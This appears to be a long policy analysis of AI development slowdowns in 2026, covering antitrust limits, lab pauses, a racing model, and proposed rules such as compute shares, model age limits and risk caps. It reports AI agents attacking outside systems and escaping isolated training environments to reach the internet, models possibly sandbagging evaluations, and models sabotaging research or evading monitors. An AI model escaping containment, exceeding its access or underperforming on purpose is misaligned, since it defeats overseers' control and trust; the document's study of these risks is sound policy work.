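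It is reasonable to suspect that leading labs might use a safety agreement to limit competition. Large labs can afford expensive safety rules more easily than small ones, and a joint delay would ease the competitive pressure on each of them. But a sincere safety agreement would have some of the same effects, so officials couldn't judge the labs' motives by the effect on competition. They would have to look at what the labs did with the extra time.

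Private plaintiffs filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after the lab leaders endorsed a slower pace (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust*). The filing doesn't prove that the labs made an agreement, but it gives lawyers a concrete reason to keep labs out of talks about coordinating on safety.

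### The legal remedies on offer

Labs can ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan and say whether it would probably object. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argues that genuine work on safety and security needs no antitrust exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. A review would suit joint testing or the exchange of incident reports, because labs can describe exactly what they plan to share. The department would be less likely to object if the labs shared nothing about prices, customers or product plans, and if each company made its own decisions.

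General antitrust guidance, which Anthropic requested in 2024, would save labs from asking about each plan separately. The Department of Justice is reportedly considering an update, and in November 2026 contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether labs need clearer rules. Guidance would help most with joint standards, which can improve every product but can also shut out smaller companies.

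Felstead proposes that Congress go further and create safe harbours, which protect a defined kind of cooperation from legal action. These would be based on existing laws for sharing information and for joint research. One such law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harms, and limits the damages if the partners register the venture. Holland & Knight thinks the Act only partly protects agreements about pace.

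An official's promise not to sue doesn't stop a customer or competitor from suing. Labs that want to agree on release dates would therefore need Congress to change antitrust law. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers have so far resisted. If the government set a speed limit, each lab could obey it without making any agreement with its rivals.

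## What does one lab achieve by slowing down alone?

A lab can delay its own model without an agreement with anyone, so competition law doesn't prevent this. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down twice in 2026. How much this reduced the danger depends on how they used the time and how their rivals responded.

### The careful lab's dilemma

In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, compared AI development to a race in which a single mine could endanger every competitor. A lab that hurries might cause the disaster itself, but if it holds back, a less careful developer might deploy a dangerous system first. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem. It remains even after a lab has built a system that is both powerful and safe, because others may still be building dangerous ones.

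Karnofsky assumes that it is hard to tell whether an AI system is dangerous. Training a system not to misbehave may teach it to hide its aims until people can no longer stop it. A lab might therefore need much less work to make a product safe enough to sell than to rule out a catastrophe.

He hopes that careful developers can together "contain" careless ones, by keeping them from deploying dangerous AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe. The careful developers may need powerful AI of their own to do this, so a careful lab that stopped work completely could leave the strongest systems to careless developers. Amodei rejects a full stop for a similar reason, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

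Karnofsky suggests six things that careful developers and governments can do:

- Work on alignment, for example by building systems with limited aims, having AI systems check one another and studying how they work inside.
- Measure how dangerous systems are and demonstrate the dangers to others, who may then slow down too.
- Avoid races through deals between developers, from sharing safety information to merging.
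- Share safety methods widely, but guard model weights and anything else that would help a careless developer catch up.
- Build up monitoring that can find and stop dangerous projects anywhere, starting with companies' own rules and moving on to laws and treaties.
- Deploy safe systems quickly for defence, such as finding and repairing security flaws.

The last of these requires a system close to the best in the world, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's Glasswing partners used to repair software. Most of the others don't require a lab to be first. A lab six weeks behind can still do all six, so Karnofsky's argument is much stronger against dropping out of the race than against a short delay.

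The argument also assumes that the careful lab will use its lead well. Karnofsky himself warns that a lab can easily persuade itself that its systems are safer than everyone else's and that it should therefore go ahead. Anthropic's record is mixed. It gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, but it also loosened its promise to pause, and a break-in by one of its models went unnoticed for about seven months.

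A comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates the case for staying in the race with rough numbers. Suppose a lab thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if another lab does. If it has an even chance of being first, then by its own estimates the chance of a good outcome is 70% if it stays in the race and 60% if it stops alone.

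But the lab's presence may also make every lab hurry. If the extra competition lowered both figures by ten points, staying in would give a 60% chance, no better than leaving. The 80% is also the lab's own figure, and each of its rivals could make the same calculation with the figures reversed.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI was the first lab to pause. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and while it suspected that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical cyber level, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its safeguards and monitoring. Work on its next product continued, and Astra reached its first customers on 3 September.

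At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July. Anthropic describes a narrower pause, of its riskier reinforcement learning environments. It also temporarily stopped outside partners' cyber tests, but still released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In August, while both companies were holding back some training, Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3.

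OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models but kept selling its existing products. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders may have thought the pause was still on. During the pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

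OpenAI spent much of the time attacking its own defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved frontier training into offline environments and used its strongest models to look for ways to escape them. The models found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services. They escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no easy way for the models to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

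One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about it. The fix protects people whether or not any other lab slows down.

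On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining comes first, so this delay falls earlier in a model's development than the other three slowdowns. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on frontier models to projects such as alignment.

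The delay doesn't affect Anthropic's current models, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the company's other research and development continues. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic was in a good position to wait because its Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index that month.

Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training any later model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). This gives staff two weeks to study a new model before using it to help build the next one. They can still use the previous model for that research, so the rule delays the gain from each new model without stopping the work.

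Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the best score rises about 1.6 points in six weeks and less than half a point in 11 days. In June only 0.3 points separated OpenAI and Anthropic, so a six-week delay could decide which of them is ahead. It would also use up a noticeable part of the American lead over Chinese labs, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to 12 months.

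### What one lab's restraint achieves in Gan's model

In Gan's main case, three equal labs each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then holds one lab to a lower share and works out how the other two would respond. The table compares this with a rule that holds all three labs to the same lower share.

| Share allowed | Rivals' share if only one lab is restrained | Chance of catastrophe, one lab restrained | Chance of catastrophe, all three restrained | Part of the common rule's gain that one lab achieves |
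|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Even a lab that almost stops its capability research achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. Most of the reduction comes from the lab's own research. By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61% if the lab's rivals stayed at 50%. The last four points come from the rivals slowing down to 35%.

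When one of the three labs slows down alone, the risk falls by less than a third, even though that lab causes a third of the danger. This is because the other two labs would still cause a catastrophe in most cases. Each further lab that slows down reduces the risk by more than the one before.

Much smaller delays have much smaller effects. Suppose one of the three labs slowed its research just enough to finish six weeks late, and its rivals didn't respond. By Gan's formulas, its chance of winning the main commercial prize would fall from 33% to about 31%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall by about one percentage point. Everyone else would be slightly safer, and the lab would lose very little on balance because labs in the model have already sped up to the point where a little more delay does them about as much harm as good.

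#### When rivals slow down too

Rivals may respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down or by speeding up. When one lab holds back, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize, and this has two opposite effects on the rival:

- It has more to lose. It now expects to gain more if no catastrophe happens, so it has more reason to be careful.
- Its speed may count for more. A head start changes the odds most when a lab has about an even chance of winning. A lab with a one-in-three chance moves closer to that point when a competitor drops back, so it has more reason to hurry.

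If the prize is large compared with the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins, the first effect is stronger and rivals slow down, because a better chance of winning gives them much more to lose. If the prize is relatively small, a better chance of winning adds little to what they stand to lose, and they speed up. Gan finds that the two effects balance when the prize is N(N − 2) times the value of that business, where N is the number of labs.

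With two labs this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. Both labs start with an even chance, and one lab's restraint can't bring its rival any closer to an even chance. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times the ordinary business for the others to slow down, and with four labs, more than eight times. One lab's restraint is therefore less likely to slow the others when there are more labs.

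Gan's main case has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times the business, so it is exactly at the threshold. In this case, rivals don't react to very slight restraint but slow down after a large amount. Nobody has measured the real ratio of prize to business, so we can't use the model to predict whether Anthropic's delay made OpenAI speed up or slow down.

### How one lab's restraint could achieve more

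A long lead helps a lab that slows down alone, but perhaps less than one would expect. A lab that is a year ahead can wait six weeks and still have the best system, so the system remains useful for defence. But in Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds by the same amount. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, and a six-week delay would reduce this to about 53%, roughly the same loss as if it were level with its rivals. Leading labs may therefore be as reluctant to delay as other labs.

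Outsiders also have to be able to check the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs and would use its computing power to improve a model it had just finished pretraining. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a public deception. That is possible, but an inspection would be more reliable than counting on a whistleblower. METR's team at Anthropic could, in principle, confirm when pretraining began and how the computers were used in the meantime.

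OpenAI has tried to make progress easier to compare by publishing its models' scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a lab had really slowed down, its scores should improve more slowly. But OpenAI's scores come from internal code that outsiders can't verify. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between labs and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore make its models much more capable without their perplexity scores improving.

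#### Promises that depend on rivals

A lab can promise to slow down if its rivals do the same. It gives up nothing until they accept, and it can't fall behind labs that are also slowing down. This is close to Anthropic's position. In June 2026 it said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should set the rules.

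Anthropic's safety policy allows the company to stop delaying once it no longer has a significant lead, so its commitment weakens as rivals get closer. A promise to match rivals would instead become stronger as more of them joined. Both companies' policies already allow them to lower their own standards in response to a careless rival. If they also promised to raise their standards in response to a careful rival, that rival would get something in return for its restraint.

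Such a promise is only worth making if the labs can detect cheating. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to go as slowly as a common rule would require doesn't hold, because each lab gains by speeding up again. But labs in the model choose their speed once and can't respond to a rival that breaks its word. If they could, the benefit of cheating would depend heavily on how long it went unnoticed. Secretly gaining one month on two equal rivals would raise a lab's chance of winning the prize by less than two percentage points, while gaining a year would raise it by about 22. OpenAI says it paused in September without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, which suggests that labs can't yet observe each other well enough to detect cheating.

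#### Setting an example

Other labs may also copy a lab's restraint. Gan's model leaves this out, because the rivals in it respond only to a change in their chances. If both rivals had copied a lab that cut its research share to 10%, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to 52% instead of 68%. Amodei now accepts that a lab's example can influence others to some extent even when that lab isn't in the lead, which is relevant because a lab that slows down can lose its lead.

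In 2026, labs copied each other's commitments more readily than their delays. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators within days. Hours after Amodei announced the six-week delay, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal for shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, they cited OpenAI's September pause as a safety measure taken despite the competitive disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer, but each had its own incidents to deal with, so neither was necessarily following the other.

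### What the companies gave up

Some critics think these announcements are mainly for show. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compares Altman's warning to a headline from a satirical newspaper, since Altman runs one of the companies responsible for the speed of progress. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* points out that OpenAI announced more powerful models in the months after its pause. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after it resumed training.

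KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the announcement came 11 days after Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. Amodei says in his essay only that the decision to delay was recent, so it is unclear whether Anthropic made it before or after selling the shares. He also proposes a new AI law in the essay, and a commenter noted that the six weeks end close to the start of the new Congress. A visible sacrifice could make lawmakers more willing to listen to Anthropic.

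These motives are plausible, but the delay still has value. Anthropic put off its next generation of models while OpenAI was releasing new ones, and it now has shareholders who may object. Moving more than 100 specialists is probably the more convincing sacrifice, because they can't improve the company's next model while they are working on alignment. A delay may sacrifice nothing if it falls in a natural gap in the company's schedule.

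Slowing down also benefited the companies themselves, since better security protects a lab's most valuable property and a better-aligned model is easier to sell. OpenAI could hardly have continued training as before when its agents could reach the internet, so its September pause was more an emergency repair than a sacrifice for the common good. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a lab will slow down voluntarily if, as Amodei says, no incident prompted it.

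Anthropic will face a harder test in January. If its security and alignment work isn't finished by then, the company will have to either wait longer or start training a model before meeting its own standard for doing so.

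## How could a slowdown be applied to every leading lab?

A rule that bound every leading lab would remove the main drawback of waiting, because a lab that held back would no longer fall behind rivals that didn't. By late July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the technology and oversight that would make a deliberate slowdown possible. The signatories, who include Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but they warned that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI once AI research is automated.

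More specific proposals followed. In August, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described four options for the US government. On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles, including a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposed an evolving limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

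| Rule | What it limits | Who checks | A likely way around it | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | All improvement of frontier models | Auditors | Preparing training data in advance | Existing models stay on sale |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Computing power left for capability research | Auditors inside the lab, helped by whistleblowers | Getting training data from a supposed customer | More capacity for customers, but new models arrive later |
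| Nine-month age limit | Which models may help with AI research | Auditors who can see what the models do | Passing off AI research as other work | Public release tends to come before research use |
| Cap on estimated risk | Each company's risk per month | Several outside assessors | Persuading the assessors that the risk is low | Depends on the evidence of safety |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Use of a new model to improve future ones | Embedded evaluators | Passing off capability research as safety work | Release and research use may begin at about the same time |
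| OpenAI's evolving limit | How capable models become | Shared tests | Improving a model in ways the tests miss | More powerful models wait for better safeguards |

### Rationing computing power

The simplest option is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including those that labs use only internally. A government could enforce it by letting labs use their computing power only to serve customers. Auditors would have to check that the customers were real, but they wouldn't have to judge anyone's research. Staff could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and a lab that saw the halt coming could stockpile AI-generated training data. Taken literally, the rule would also leave no computing power for safety research. The AI Futures Project therefore sees a halt as a stopgap until the government can enforce rules that let training resume.

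The second option lets some research continue. Each lab would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, or 50,000 chips for a lab with a million. In Gan's main case, three competing labs use half their computing power to make models more capable. Labs could keep earning money from customers and meet the safety share by donating computing power to non-profits.

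The labs have to publish the safety research because a regulator would struggle to tell it apart from capability research. Many projects mix the two, and the lab knows far more about them than the regulator does. If a lab secretly used its safety share to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost and then have to give the results to its competitors. The same incentive stops labs from racing in Gan's model when they publish everything.

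A lab that publishes its safety experiments may keep its best methods out of them to prevent leaks, and the experiments would then reveal less about the models that matter most. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5% of computing power, let labs withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, and raise the share to 25% once the arrangement worked. It assumes that even then, published safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of computing power directly on capabilities.

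The customer share has a loophole too. A lab could sell access to an outside company, have it generate training data with the lab's own model, and then buy that data. Labs would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors with extensive access would check how the computing power was used, and harsh penalties would make it riskier for a lab to rely on its employees' silence.

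Fixed shares also become less effective as labs grow. A lab that doubles its computing power can use twice as much of it for capability research and still keep to 5%, and better methods let it achieve more with the same chips. The government would therefore have to measure capabilities directly, for instance with a version of Epoch AI's index that included private tests and internal models, and tighten the shares if progress was too fast. Labs might train their models to underperform on those tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and looking for hidden ability.

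### Making new models wait

A government could instead limit which models labs use in their research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Labs now often use a model internally for months before releasing it. Under this rule, they would tend to release a model before using it in their research.

Suppose a lab finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and needs three months for testing and safeguards. It can sell the model from 1 April but can't use it for AI research until 1 October. For those six months, customers have a better model than the lab may use for its own AI research, which the AI Futures Project calls a "negative internal-public gap". Governments and outside researchers can see what the model does before it speeds up the development of its successor. The rule also delays the point when a model is capable enough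 to sabotage AI research or train the next model to share its aims.

An age limit could make careless release more likely unless it came with strict checks before release. The rule doesn't require the lab to release the model, but a model that can't help with research earns back little of its cost until customers pay for it, so the lab has a reason to hurry. The lab would also have less experience using the model before outsiders got access. A total halt would create similar pressure to sell any model that was already finished.

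Amodei suggests a much shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If testing takes three months, customers and research teams would get the model at about the same time. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control. The comparison has some support from METR, which found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

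At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 10.5 points behind the best, slightly less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. A model that is 60 to 90 days old is only about 2 to 3.5 points behind. Both gaps would widen if progress sped up, so a wait slows labs most when AI is improving fastest. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept such a rule more easily, because if they are right, it will slow labs only a little.

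Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in capability research. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks development has to stop, considers this far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. These totals are upper limits, because a lab can continue its research with the previous model during each wait.

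Any waiting rule requires someone to decide what counts as AI research. Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its 14-day wait, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies. The AI Futures Project would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research only if the exemptions did not make the rule too easy to evade. One solution is to allow safety research only on the share of a lab's computing power used for work it must publish.

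If a wait bound only the leading labs, a start-up could use a newly released model for AI research immediately and sell its findings to the lab that made the model. To close this gap, a law would have to treat research that a lab buys like research it does itself.

Auditors would also have to record when each model finished training, because outsiders can't see this. Tech Trenches similarly complains that only Anthropic knows the original schedule behind its six-week delay. Anthropic did disclose a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The disclosure shows that the company had decided to delay before it sold shares to the public, which settles one doubt about its motives, but it doesn't let anyone confirm the dates.

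According to *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at detecting misuse. A model can therefore start helping with capability research after two weeks while the public waits much longer. Anthropic has good reason to withhold a model that criminals could use, but using it internally in the meantime widens the gap between internal and public access, which a nine-month limit would tend to reverse.

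### Capping the risk itself

Slowing down is only a means of reducing risk, so the AI Futures Project would ideally have the government limit the risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over an upcoming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit, such as 1% a month.

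That limit is very high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 17 months, the combined risk would be about 40%. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the contrast, but thinks that even 1% could be very hard to achieve while AI is changing rapidly.

Under a cap, unlike a simple speed limit, labs benefit from taking precautions. A lab could stay below the cap by using a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, by paying for more monitoring, or by withdrawing a model that had tried to tamper with its successor. It could also move faster when it had strong evidence of safety. With fixed computing shares, by contrast, most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later,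 when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research.

A risk cap is difficult to apply because nobody can measure the chance of a takeover as they can measure computing power. Suppose three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.3%, 0.6% and 2.4%. The average is 1.1%, above the cap, so the company has to cut its risk. If the government replaces the most worried assessor with one who agrees with the lowest estimate, the average falls to 0.4%, below the cap, and the company can carry on. Companies would press for lenient assessors, and a government could use strict ones to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project acknowledges both dangers. It recommends starting with a simpler rule, either computing shares or an age limit, and moving to a risk cap once capable assessors exist.

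### Requiring safeguards to keep up

Amodei's law would combine a waiting period with limits on what labs may train and release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describe its other requirements:

- A lab would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
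- A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity and for loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside each lab.
- Labs would need matching improvements in safety and security before training or deploying models above set levels of capability.

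Amodei's law would differ most from current American law by letting the government block a model before a lab starts using it internally. California requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, but they don't need permission. Under Amodei's law, officials would have to follow a defined procedure, which might have prevented some of the confusion over the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

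Thezvi supports risk reports and outside tests but doubts that either would have much force. The government's power to block a model would help only if the law specified how much risk is unacceptable and who decides when the evidence is mixed. The law would also need to set how much safety must improve at each capability level. If each lab set these thresholds itself, they would have the same weakness as the labs' current safety frameworks.

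Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum, so that states can set stricter rules. Companies would also remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed the law. Liability can't replace testing, because nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. But liability gives a lab a reason to fix a danger that the official tests don't cover.

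Altman and Brockman's proposal has the more ambitious aim of limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that even a well-intentioned system could be hard to control if people couldn't understand it. The limit could rise as safeguards improve or as people become more capable. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would require labs to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour before building more powerful ones.

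The labs would compare their progress partly by perplexity, which OpenAI has begun to publish for its own models. If a model gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight. A lower score means better prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate to be one of several shared measures. He quotes a METR employee who would rather pace AI development by perplexity than by computing power, because much of AI's recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

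The scores are comparable only if the labs test their models on the same text and adjust for how each model divides it. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of one in eight. Another splits the word into three pieces and gives each a probability of one in two. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of eight and the second a perplexity of two. Labs can correct for this by measuring perplexity per character rather than per piece.

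No perplexity score marks the point at which a model becomes more intelligent than people. Labs or regulators would still have to decide how much monitoring each score requires, and add other tests for abilities the model gains after pretraining. The proposal is therefore more a way to set a limit than a limit a regulator could enforce today. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that limits on how smart a model may become were already a major topic in early October at The Curve, a conference of AI executives, officials and researchers.

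### The politics in December 2026

The US government has adopted none of these rules. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration has relied on the voluntary White House Accord, which doesn't limit the pace of development. The AI Futures Project thinks the federal government could already order a slowdown with little preparation, but says that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. An agency with the power to compel audits may also need that approval.

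Democrats did well in the November midterm elections, so the new Congress may be more receptive to Amodei's ideas. Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him. Supporters of regulation also disagree about how far to go. Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, while Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. In September he urged labs to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time to pass.

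The most common objection is that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, so they would lose one source of progress. The US could speed up again if China was about to take the lead, but only if American officials could tell in time how capable China's best unreleased models were. The one-year figure is also only a forecast.

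Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety, but he also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Thezvi lists three export-control bills that Amodei supports. The controls could help preserve the American lead, which would give American labs more room to slow down. But they also make it harder to persuade China that a joint slowdown isn't a way to hold it back. The state-run Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global rule-making.

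In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline is a smaller step than a slowdown, because it doesn't limit what either country's labs may build. But if agents escaped from a lab in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick warning could limit the damage and keep officials from mistaking the attack for an act of war.

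The UK prime minister has called for a global pact, with support from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. A pact that slowed development would have to include the United States and China, and each would want proof that the other was complying. Auditors inside known companies would not be enough, because a government could hide a data centre. The AI Futures Project recommends developing hardware that shows how chips are being used, and preventing a build-up of unmonitored computing power before any agreement begins. These preparations would take time, but an international agreement could last for years. The United States could probably sustain a slowdown alone for only about a year.

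### Would the rules shut out small firms?

David Sacks argues that such rules would protect the leading labs by shutting out small firms. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, similarly argues in Freedom Bunker that labs with large legal teams would write the rules and then use them to keep others out.

Most small firms would be exempt from the rules that the labs and the AI Futures Project propose. Parekh reports that Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. An earlier Anthropic framework also applied to developers of the most capable models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The AI Futures Project's options apply to frontier companies, and OpenAI's first threshold concerns models more powerful than today's best. A company that builds a video tool on someone else's model would not need an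 embedded evaluator. It might benefit from a rule that reserved 70% of the labs' computing power for customers, since a larger supply would probably lower prices.

The charge is stronger for a company trying to catch up with the leaders. As it approached the frontier, it would have to pay for security tests, risk assessments and evaluators, perhaps before it had much revenue. A minimum customer share would be especially hard on a new lab with no product, because it would have no customers to use 70% of its computing power. A government could phase in that rule as a lab's sales grew. It shouldn't exempt small companies from safety tests altogether, because a small company with a dangerous model can do as much harm as a large one.

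The rules also differ in how they affect the leading labs' relative positions. If every lab must wait 90 days after training a model, a lab that finishes a month before its rivals is still a month ahead when the wait ends. A ceiling on capability lets rivals catch up while the leader improves its safeguards. Requiring each lab to devote a minimum share of its computing power to research favours the lab with the most, since 5% of a large total supports more research than 5% of a small one. If Anthropic only wanted to protect its lead, the wait would suit it better than the capability thresholds that Amodei also proposes.

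Hot Air has a different objection, that AI safety organisations are too close to Anthropic, through funding and personal relationships, to judge its rivals fairly. This is a reason for the government to vet evaluators for conflicts of interest and assign them to labs, instead of letting the labs choose. Le Pogam also asks who would watch the officials with the power to stop a model. That concern applies most to a risk cap, because officials could favour one company through their choice of assessors. Favouritism would be harder to hide with a fixed wait, since every leading lab would wait the same number of days.

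## Would a shared slowdown make deployment safer?

A rule that slows every leading lab gives all of them more time to learn how to prevent disasters. But people keep using existing AI systems in the meantime, and each month of use adds some risk. The delay therefore makes AI safer only if what researchers learn lowers the risk by more than the extra months of use raise it.

### Two kinds of hazard

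Gan's model of a takeoff period has two sources of danger. "State hazard" comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how much capability labs add, not on how long they take. A slower pace therefore adds months of state hazard without changing the step hazard.

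Safety research can outweigh this, because the knowledge it produces reduces both hazards. Let h be the state hazard, k the step hazard for each unit of capability, v the speed at which capability grows and S the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard at any moment is

**(h + k × v) × e^(−S)**

In Gan's main case, a month of safety research adds 0.086 to S, which lowers both hazards by about 8% at any given level of capability. After a year, they are 64% lower.

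Suppose three labs that would face a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed all pause for a year at the start of the takeoff. Their systems are still fairly weak, so using them for another year adds little danger. If safety research continues and computing power stays the same, the chance of catastrophe falls to 40%. If researchers learn nothing useful during the year, the chance rises to about 76% by Gan's formula. When Gan assumes that safety knowledge never grows, every month of delay adds risk, and even labs acting together would have no reason to slow down.

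Delay also helps less when the takeoff is short. For labs racing at full speed in the main case, another month of delay removes 10.8% of the hazard through extra knowledge and adds 2.6% through exposure. If the same danger were concentrated in nine months instead of 18, another month would remove 11.0% and add 6.4%.

The best time to pause depends on how quickly researchers learn. In Gan's main case, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range, which labs cross in the last three months if they go at full speed. By Gan's formulas, a one-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 72%. The same pause at the halfway point lowers it only to 74%, because the systems in use by then are much more dangerous.

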